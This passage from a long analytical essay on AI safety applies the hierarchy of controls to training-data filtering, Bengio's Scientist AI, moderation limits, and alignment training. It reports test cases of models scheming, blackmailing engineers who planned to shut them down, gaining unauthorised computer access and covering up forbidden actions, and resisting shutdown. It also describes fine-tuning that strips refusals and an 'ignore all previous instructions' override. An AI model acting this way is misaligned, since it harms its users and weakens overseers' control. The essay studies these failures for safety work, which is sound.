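Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, which might make a model less able and less inclined to do so. Gradient routing may offer another way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends it to training by trial and error. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, what the model learns from it goes mainly into an add-on that the developer can remove. The method depends on the detector, so it would miss a trait that appears only after release.

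Some dangerous knowledge may be too close to useful knowledge for any filter to separate them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that harmful and harmless science share the same words, concepts and chains of cause and effect. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker before each, so that the model learns the material but also learns which parts to refuse to discuss. This would spare the useful science, but it isn't minimisation, because the knowledge stays in the model and the protection depends on refusals.

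All of these experiments used stand-ins such as medicine, exam questions or viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues state that they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The models were also far smaller than those that companies sell. The trend with size is encouraging so far, since three separate groups found that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models than from smaller ones. Roland and colleagues found this in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

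The trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford could use labels from models much more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer at the frontier has no such model to use. They still expect filtering to help, because a monitoring program has more to detect when a model has to work out a dangerous subject step by step.

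A filter can remove any subject its owner chooses. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that blocking keywords and websites can remove a historical event from a model's knowledge, and that classifiers can remove a whole viewpoint. Someone who tampers with public text can also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a good reason to want developers to disclose what they remove, though it doesn't make it wrong to filter out weapons knowledge.

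### Filtering in released models

By 2025, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. The same statement could therefore describe careful filtering or the removal of a few websites. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, is more specific. Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and left filters aimed at individual harms to future work.

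The clearest examples come from biology. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This worsened its predictions about viral mutations but barely changed those about other proteins. Both models have open weights, and another group has since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viruses and improved some of its risky abilities.

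Anthropic has tried to limit a skill rather than a body of facts. In April 2026 it disclosed that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. It later avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that model still improved substantially at those tasks because it had become more capable in general.

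Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found software flaws 79.4% of the time, almost as often as Mythos 5 (80%), a model with stronger cyber abilities. But Opus 5 turned flaws into working attacks in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Finding a flaw in a program is close to understanding the program, so a developer may be unable to withhold that ability from a model that writes good code. The ability to build a working attack may be easier to separate. Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 can't settle this, because the models also differ in other ways, and skipping cyber exercises is a milder measure than removing every text on the subject. Anthropic relies on classifiers to block requests for the attacks that Opus 5 can still build.

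## Substitution: non-agentic, narrow and restricted systems

Filtering changes a model's knowledge but leaves it the same kind of system. Substitution means asking whether a less hazardous kind of AI could do the same job.

The most detailed proposal is for a general system that predicts but does not act. Other researchers propose dividing general ability among many limited services, or building a separate narrow model for each task. A developer can also run the same system under milder conditions, an approach chemical engineers call moderation.

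### How Scientist AI would answer a question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it.

In Scientist AI, a world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The system's answer is only a number, such as 0.05.

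The world model gives each theory a weight:

weight ∝ P(data | theory) × 2⁻ᴸ

The first factor is the probability of the data if the theory is true, so theories that fit the data get more weight. In the second, L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, and each extra bit halves the weight. To answer a question, the inference machine takes the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

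Suppose two theories of equal length fit everything known about a new drug. One implies that the drug is safe and the other that it damages the liver. The system would put the chance of liver damage at 50%. Ordinary training could instead produce a network that confidently predicts either outcome, because both theories fit the data equally well. But if the harmful theory took ten more bits to describe, the system's estimate would fall to about 0.1% until new data favoured that theory. The method therefore gives less weight to dangers that have more complicated explanations.

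Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average over them. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that their planned methods had been tried only on specialised theories, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models.

A language model learns to predict what people write, including lies, flattery and expressions of a wish to survive. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with a label on each claim. "The Earth is flat" would be labelled as something a certain person wrote at a certain time. Only measurements, proofs and the results of programs would be labelled as facts.

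Training would then make the system estimate whether the Earth is flat, as one possible explanation of why the person wrote it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that a better explanation may be that a group of people share a false belief. A user could then ask what is true, not just what someone would say.

### Why it should have no goals of its own

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to report a probability, and its training should leave it with no preference about what happens next.

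Scientist AI's main protection against developing goals is a training rule that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls consequence invariance. Nothing in the training may depend on the effects of the system's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts defeat and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for successful forecasts could likewise learn to make them come true if people acted on them. Scientist AI would instead train on a fixed set of data, and its developers would not be allowed to choose between versions according to how well their forecasts turned out after release.

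Other features of the 2025 design support this rule. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a plan. Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the weighting of theories, so the system cannot serve a hidden goal by choosing among equally good answers. A theory that included a hidden agenda would also be longer than one without, so it would get less weight.

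Forecasts that affect their own outcome are harder to deal with. An election forecast could sway voters, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the forecast's influence from the calculation, but the forecast can still sway voters once it is published.

The 2026 paper also puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

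chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper defines R using a thought experiment in which predictors are drawn at random before any training and grouped by how well they would score. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a planned disaster would need false reassurance on many separate questions, and random errors rarely fit together so well. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

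The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on the two numbers, which the paper argues are small but does not measure. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they share some feature that it rewards. The limit also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions written to trick the system, or agents that people build from it. The paper lists what the labelling of claims must achieve but does not give a finished method.

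### A guardrail for agents

Bengio and colleagues think companies may build powerful agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI to check them. The agent submits each action to the predictor before carrying it out. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if the estimate is above a limit people have set.

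The predictor can check its own answers in the same way. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before the user sees that figure, the system compares the chance of harm if it answers with the chance if it does not. Answering carries a 30% chance of harm, which is far too high, so the system withholds the prediction.

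A Scientist AI is a substitute when it does a job in place of an agent, but an active engineering control when it monitors one. In the second case, the agent's hazards remain and the predictor has to detect each dangerous action. The toxin example also relies on an active control, because the predictor contains enough information to judge the recipe and only the check keeps that information from the user.

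An agent could look for actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as users look for prompts that get past a filter. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor should therefore estimate how far it can trust each answer, and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system might withhold knowledge but argues that it would not lie. A guardrail can handle this by blocking an action when it gets no answer.

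The 2025 paper adds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. This is demanding, since it would require training a predictor as capable as the best agents available.

### What exists so far

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. Its managers had not decided what they would sell, but their immediate aim was to build a guardrail for existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

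Only one of LawZero's research summaries describes an experiment, and it uses existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that someone is training it, but the experiment does not test Scientist AI.

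The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that developers can turn growing ability into better explanations instead of open-ended agency. The first product may not test that bet, because the 2025 plan was to begin with a guardrail fine-tuned from a language model that had already learned to imitate people, and to train a Scientist AI from scratch later. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to check the assumptions behind its safety argument.

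### Limited services and narrow models

Eric Drexler proposed a different substitute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that people could get the benefits of general AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. A translation service, for instance, needs wide knowledge of the world, but its job ends when it delivers the text. General ability would come from the whole collection, which would include services that develop new services as needed.

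Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One AI service could propose designs, another could calculate the loads, and a third could look for flaws. The city's engineers would choose between the results at each stage, and no service would need a goal that lasts beyond its own task.

Drexler wrote before companies began selling one general model for almost every purpose. If a translation product runs on such a model, the model can still write malware, even though the product may look like a bounded service. Dividing the work into services is a substitution only if the models that provide them lack the hazard. Otherwise, the service boundaries are barriers around a general model, which makes them engineering controls at best.

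Services can also combine to form an agent. If software passes each service's output to the next and no person makes decisions between steps, the collection pursues the goal of whoever started it.

A narrow model is a simpler substitute. Bengio and colleagues mention two ways to make one: training it on limited data for a single task, and distillation, in which it learns from a more general model. They think even a narrow agent, such as a self-driving car, might be safe to operate if it can do little outside its domain.

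How far narrow models can replace general ones depends on the job. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are valuable to science, but they are only one step towards a drug. Someone still has to choose which protein to target and test whether the drug helps patients. Developers can build narrow models for the steps they know about, but a single system that handles every step, including those nobody foresaw, would have to be general.

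A narrow model can still be dangerous if its one ability is dangerous. A model of viral proteins has no goals and no power to act, yet it might help someone design a virus. A developer who makes a narrow model by distillation needs the general model first and still has it afterwards, like a hospital that buys safer needles but keeps the old ones.

### When a predictor becomes an agent

The line between predicting and acting is less clear than these proposals suggest. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which has no such preference. But a developer could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If a person always plays the top-rated move, the person and the classifier together are a chess player. A few lines of code could then replace the person, creating a chess program without any change to the classifier.

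People could convert Scientist AI into an agent in the same way. A program could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, report the result, and ask again. The 2025 paper describes this conversion and warns that a user could do it by accident. It requires permission to ask many questions but no access to the weights. So Scientist AI does badly on the test of whether anyone can undo a measure without rebuilding the system, at least where the hazard is the power to act.

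Substitution works better where the hazard is a hidden goal. An agent that has learned a goal in training chooses outputs to achieve that goal, and will choose different ones if people try to stop it. A predictor that works as intended gives the answer best supported by its data, whatever the user plans to do with that answer. When a program turns the predictor into an agent, the goal is in that program, where people can read and change it.

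A goal that everyone can read may still lead to a dangerous plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the plans most likely to succeed could bring back the problems of reward-seeking agents. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it. That answer could be honest. The guardrail might withhold it, but the safety would then come from an active control rather than from the substitution.

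How a developer trains a system is probably a better guide to its agency than whether its outputs are called predictions or actions. A system that took many actions a second and successfully learned from a company's share price over several years would almost certainly be a powerful agent. A system that learns only from how well its answers explain a fixed set of data is much less likely to become one. This comparison assumes that both use the same amount of computing. If the second system needed far more to become equally useful, the extra computing could make it more likely to develop goals by accident.

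### What buyers want

Unless governments ban general agents, a substitute has to compete with them. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals. A company that wants software wants the finished program, and a non-agentic system that only estimates the probability that a given design would work doesn't provide it.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that cannot act will also be worse at science. For example, people who take a certain vitamin may be healthier because it works, or because healthy people are more likely to take it. The surest way to find out is to act, by giving the vitamin to some people and not to others. A laboratory that lets its AI seek out this kind of evidence should learn faster than one that does not.

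The 2025 paper answers that Scientist AI could learn from the results of past experiments and propose the experiment most likely to show which theory is right, which people could then carry out. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor could never learn about causes, but it does not show that a predictor would keep up with an agent. Each round of experiments has to wait for a person, so a company in a race will be tempted to connect the predictor directly to a robotic laboratory.

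Bengio now also plans to build an agent that would use the honest predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes much of the same mathematics can show that this agent is safe. If he is right, buyers would get an agent with less risk of hidden goals. But the published argument does not cover agents, and this one would have the power to act that the original design was meant to limit.

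### A safer substitute with a new hazard

Chemists speak of a regrettable substitution when a replacement turns out to have a serious hazard of its own. Many car mechanics used to clean brakes with chlorinated solvents, which raised concerns about cancer and pollution. Some manufacturers switched to cleaners containing hexane, which reduced those hazards, but doctors had known for decades that hexane could damage nerves. In 2001 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described mechanics in California who had used such cleaners and developed nerve damage, with numbness in their hands and feet.

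Scientist AI could go wrong in a similar way, because its designers compare it with agents mainly on the risk of hidden goals. Alignment training makes an ordinary chatbot refuse to help make a toxin. LawZero writes that its predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. The protection against misuse is in the software around the predictor, so a thief who copied only the predictor would have an accurate adviser on weapons that never refuses. Thieves can also train the refusals out of an ordinary model, so the difference may be small, but the substitute is more hazardous in this respect.

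Using one guardrail for many agents would create another hazard. If several companies relied on the same predictor and it misjudged one kind of harm, it would mistakenly approve the same kind of harmful action for all their agents. *AI Safety* suggests adding other controls that are partly independent of the predictor.

LawZero expects the usual tricks for manipulating chatbots to be much less effective on the predictor, which would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote, not as a command. LawZero adds that this needs more study, and the 2026 safety argument excludes questions designed to deceive the system. For misuse more generally, the 2025 paper calls for guardrails, security and laws, which may well be enough but are lower in the hierarchy of controls. An assessor comparing a predictor with an agent therefore has to consider dangerous abilities and copies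 of the weights, as well as goals.

### Running the same system under milder conditions

Diluting ammonia with water makes a leak less dangerous without replacing the ammonia. A developer can similarly moderate an AI system by giving it shorter tasks, limiting it to fewer domains or running it more slowly.

Suppose a company that runs driverless taxis finds that its cars sometimes drive into construction closures on freeways. It could take the cars off freeways and keep them running on city streets while its engineers work on the software.

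Keeping the cars off freeways would make the worst crashes less severe even if the software made the same mistakes. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has almost seven times as much energy at 65 miles an hour as at 25. This is moderation in the chemical engineers' sense, because the reduction in severity does not depend on the car detecting a hazard.

The withdrawal would not by itself correct the software, and city streets expose more pedestrians and cyclists to any mistake. It could also move some risk elsewhere. If the cars crash less often on freeways than human drivers do, passengers who switch to human drivers for those trips become less safe. The restriction is also easy to lift, because the company can send the same cars back unchanged.

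The same kinds of limit can apply to a general agent.

| Limit | What it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tasks | Harm that takes many steps | The agent saves notes in a file and carries on in its next task |
| Fewer domains | Mistakes in settings the agent handles badly | The operator adds domains because customers ask for them |
| Lower speed or fewer copies | Damage done before a person can step in | Many customers run the agent at once |

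Ammonia solution stays dilute unless someone concentrates it, but an operator can usually change a limit on an AI system in seconds. A capable agent might also find a way to change it. Limits built into hardware are harder to change, because a small computer cannot run 10,000 copies of a large model whatever its settings are. A limit that is only a setting is closer to an engineering control than to substitution, and one that is only a company's promise is an administrative control.

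Speed is also a less reliable measure of danger for an AI agent than for a car. Slowing a car always reduces the energy it can do damage with, but an agent slowed to a tenth of its usual speed can still send one disastrous command.

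## Where alignment training belongs in the ordering

Most companies that sell general AI build a capable agent and rely on alignment training to make it behave well. The provisional table left open which level of the hierarchy this training belongs to. The level matters because a developer that believes it has eliminated a hazard has little reason to pay for guards against it.

### Four answers

Alignment training arguably counts as elimination when it removes a harmful goal from the model. Suppose a model has learned to flatter its users, and its developer trains that tendency away. If the training works, the developer doesn't need a filter to catch flattering answers or a rule to forbid them, because the model no longer tends to produce them.

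Others would call this substitution, because an agent always pursues something, so training must replace its goal rather than just delete it, much as a plant replaces one solvent with another. Some experiments support this view. Researchers at OpenAI describe earlier work in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also led it to give harmful advice and deceive people. These results suggest that the training had selected a harmful character, or "persona", that governed behaviour in many areas. If good traits spread similarly, alignment training could replace a bad character with a better one. But the new character may have its own faults. For example, Feakins and colleagues note that training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

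The argument for calling alignment training an engineering control is that it puts a barrier between a model's dangerous abilities and the people they could harm. A model trained to refuse questions about making nerve agents, for example, may still be able to answer them. Refusal is an active safeguard, because the model has to recognise each dangerous request and decline it.

The last answer compares the model to a worker and so classes alignment training as an administrative control. The developer writes rules, trains the model on them and adds instructions for each task. The model then has to apply them in situations that nobody foresaw, where it may misread a rule or find a reason to ignore it. Safety training for staff is an administrative control because it likewise depends on the worker to apply the rules correctly. The comparison isn't exact, since a model doesn't get tired and its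 developer can adjust its weights directly. But thousands of copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, which a company's workers rarely do.

The three tests give a different result for each answer.

| Answer | Does it survive the failure of a device? | Is it hard to undo? | Does it work without a choice to comply each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination of a harmful goal | Yes, no device is involved | Only if outsiders cannot retrain the model | Yes, no harmful goal is left to restrain |
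| Substitution of a better agent | Yes, no device is involved | Only if the old character cannot return | Yes, if the new goals hold in new situations |
| Engineering control on an ability | No, the model has to recognise the danger | No, if a little fine-tuning removes it | Yes, the user's consent is not needed |
| Administrative control on conduct | No, the model has to apply the rule correctly | No, new instructions may be enough | No, the model has to comply every time |

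The first two rows describe training that has fully worked. Whether today's training does so is a question for experiments.

### A thin layer over intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew precisely. They taught one model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. The fine-tuning strings always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

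The model seems to have learned that shortcut. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 of its internal units, it could count *a* again. They called the small addition a "wrapper" because it changed how the model used its ability but left the ability in place. Fine-tuning usually produces a wrapper, but larger adjustments sometimes changed the underlying ability too.

They then tried to remove the ability to write plot twists from models that wrote simple children's stories, by fine-tuning them to leave twists out. In one version, only 12% of the stories still had a twist, but after 30 steps of retraining, 56% did. A model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after the same retraining, so the first model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists.

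Later work found something similar in chat models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, some models complied with as many as 85.7% of the harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

Guo and colleagues traced the change through the network's layers. The internal signal for refusing remained, but the signal for complying had grown stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the model's answer with fixed words of refusal, without changing the weights, cut the success of harmful requests by 50%. They conclude that safety training mainly controls how the last layers turn a recognised danger into an answer. Restricting how fine-tuning changes the weights delayed the loss of refusals, but protected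 less as the amount of new data grew.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects other evidence that alignment is shallow. For instance, as few as ten hostile examples can undo a model's refusals, and safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. They compare a model's training sets to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the weaker spring further, and here the smaller set of data acts as the weaker spring:

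pull ∝ size of the data set × change in how well the model fits it

If a model had learned from 1,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, further fine-tuning would disturb its fit to the alignment text about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. This estimate comes from a derivation that treats a language model as an ideal program for compressing data, so it is not a reliable prediction for any particular product. But Ji and colleagues found in experiments that aligned models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour, and that larger models do so more strongly. Filtering, by contrast, worked better on larger models.

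Alignment training is therefore an active engineering control against a dangerous ability, and a weak one wherever outsiders can fine-tune the model. A customer could accidentally undo its effects while fine-tuning the model on insurance claims. These experiments tested skills and refusals, so they don't show what happens to a harmful goal.

### A tenfold fall in scheming

A model schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tried to reduce scheming with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues report that the measured rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. They classify this as reducing the risk rather than eliminating it.

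That classification is right, because elimination would leave nothing to measure. The result is still valuable, because a tenfold reduction in a serious kind of misconduct is larger than the reduction in injuries from many of the workplace measures in Dyreborg and colleagues' review. But the tests were designed to tempt the models, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a model would scheme in ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo also could not rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

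An average scheming rate of 1% could also describe two different models. One might scheme at random in about one of every 100 tasks, whatever the task. The other might never scheme in 99 kinds of situation and always in the hundredth, perhaps when it finds a way to copy its own weights. The second model still has a harmful goal, and the hundredth situation could come up often in use.

Behaviour in training is also a poor guide to goals because the same examples of good conduct are compatible with more than one goal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers intended, before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. A developer who checks only the examples of good conduct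 therefore won't know which goal the model has learned.

### Training that carries over

The best published evidence for a higher placement comes from Anthropic. In one of its fictional test scenarios, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models responded with blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of training change such behaviour, using scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

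Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and resisted it reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%. Using about three times as much training text of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of very different conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens modelled on the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which had no tools and no temptation of its own, gave careful advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

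This result supports classing alignment training as substitution rather than likening the model to a worker who merely follows orders. The model was trained on advice about other people's dilemmas, which contained no instruction against blackmail, so it must have learned something more general. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

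Alignment training may add a better character without removing the old one. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how fictional AIs behave.

The improvement also lasted through a further round of training by trial and error, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour, which makes this weaker evidence of durability. A harder test would be a long round of training that rewarded only success at tasks, like the harmless fine-tuning that broke refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

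Training a model on examples that resemble a test can also hide a hazard from an assessor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on examples that resembled the blackmail test, and then almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations very different from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. An assessor who looked only at the blackmail score would have judged the two models almost equally safe.

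### Where it has not carried over

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who leads another Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now spends much of its time investigating misconduct by models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

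The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some new situations, mostly in experiments on smaller or older models. Lindsey describes what Anthropic's staff see across their models, which now work for longer and have more tools.

In the summer of 2026, several tests showed how alignment training performs with less protection around it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took a series of unauthorised actions there.

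Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A worker who knows a rule but finds a reason why it doesn't apply today has much the same faults. The incidents fit the description of administrative controls better than any other, because the protection depended on the models' judgement, which failed.

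Training can still work well against faults that developers know how to measure. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents devised training that reduced ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could check their progress because each fault already had a public test, which a hidden goal would not have.

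An assessor can place current alignment training at different levels for different hazards. It is an active engineering control on dangerous abilities. It appears to be a partial substitution for harmful goals, but nobody can yet say how complete. Until better evidence arrives, it is prudent to treat it as an administrative control on an agent's conduct, because overrating it could lead a developer to leave out a barrier, while underrating it would only lead to some extra protection.

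### Machines that are unsure what people want

Scientist AI avoids goals altogether, but some researchers want to design agents that behave well because of the form of their goals.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out one of these designs in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell thinks the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective is a mistake, because people can't write down everything they care about. He proposes a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

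Such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. Russell and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a model that they called the off-switch game. Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a company's old files. It estimates a 70% chance that the deletion would be worth 10 points to the owner and a 30% chance that it would cost the owner 20. It can act without asking, do nothing, or let the owner decide:

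- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- doing nothing: 0
- letting the owner decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Letting the owner decide is best because the owner will stop the deletion if it would do harm. More generally, if U is the value of the action to the owner, and the owner always knows U and chooses well, then the expected value of letting the owner decide is at least as high as that of the agent's best choice alone:

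E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The argument assumes that the owner judges well and that the agent remains uncertain. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the deletion is a good idea, acting is worth 9.7 points and letting a perfect owner decide is worth 9.9. The agent then does better to ignore the owner if the owner decides wrongly more than about 2% of the time, compared with about 46% in the first example. An agent that learns quickly could therefore lose its reason to defer, even if it has misunderstood what people want and needs to be corrected.

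The design also works only if a developer can give an agent this objective, and MIRI argues that current training cannot do that. A language model trained to express doubt might express it without having the uncertainty that the argument requires.

If a developer could build Russell's agent, it would be a substitution, because its objective would differ from an ordinary agent's. It would still do worse than a true inherent measure on the first and third tests, because part of its safety would depend on the owner noticing a bad plan and making the right choice.

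### Agents that do not mind being switched off

A narrower approach targets only an agent's resistance to shutdown. An agent with almost any goal may resist, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. An early idea was to compensate the agent so that it expected the same score whether people shut it down or let it continue. Such an agent gains nothing by blocking the off switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

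The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, a POST agent that collects coins might prefer ten coins to nine if it will shut down at noon, and 100 to 90 if it will run until evening. But it has no preference between ten coins by noon and 100 by evening, so it has no reason to spend even one coin on delaying the shutdown.

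In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in simple grid worlds. An agent repeated the same task many times, choosing a short or long run each time. Its reward shrank whenever it repeated a length, so its best strategy was to choose the length at random and collect as many coins as possible either way. The trained agents largely did so.

The proposal assumes that the same training would work on a general agent, and that the agent's indifference would extend to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues and Lindsey describe the same generalisation problem. The proposal also assumes that indifference would cover indirect ways of avoiding shutdown, such as leaving a copy running on another computer.

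Training an agent to be indifferent to shutdown would eliminate only its resistance to shutdown, even if the training succeeded completely. The agent could still do a great deal of harm before anyone stopped it, so someone or something has to detect the harm in time. The design is a little like preventing a lawn mower's operator from taping down the "dead man" switch, which keeps an active safeguard working but doesn't make the blade any less sharp.

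*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* suggests keeping POST agents in reserve for developers to switch to if ordinary training produces serious resistance to shutdown. Developers could switch only if someone had already made the method work on large models.

### What would justify a higher place

Jain and colleagues' plot-twist experiment suggests a good test of elimination. Researchers could give a model a harmful goal, train the goal away, and then measure how much retraining brings it back. They would also train the goal into a similar model that never had it. If both models needed the same amount of training, the first had probably kept nothing that helped it relearn the goal. If the first needed much less, the earlier training had only suppressed the goal.

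The effects of the training would also have to hold in situations chosen by people who had no part in designing it, including long tasks with real tools. Testers should vary the model's name and role, since good conduct that depends on being called Claude is not a stable property of the system. They would need evidence that the model did not recognise the tests.

A model with a perfect test score may still fail sometimes. If it passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a thousand clean tests, for example, it could still fail three in every thousand tasks. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million clean tests, all typical of the tasks it will do. Kutasov and colleagues accordingly do not treat Opus 4.5's perfect score of zero on their tests as a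 guarantee.

Combining several alignment methods would help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten methods that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail under the same conditions. A developer who claims a higher level for a combination of methods would have to show that they fail for different reasons.

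Because tests of behaviour are limited, a strong case for elimination would also need evidence from inside the model. One team could secretly train harmful goals into some models and remove them from others, and a second team could try to tell which were which. If the second team succeeded reliably, its methods would be worth trusting on a model whose goals nobody knew. Such methods are becoming more urgent because what a model writes may reveal less than before about why it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

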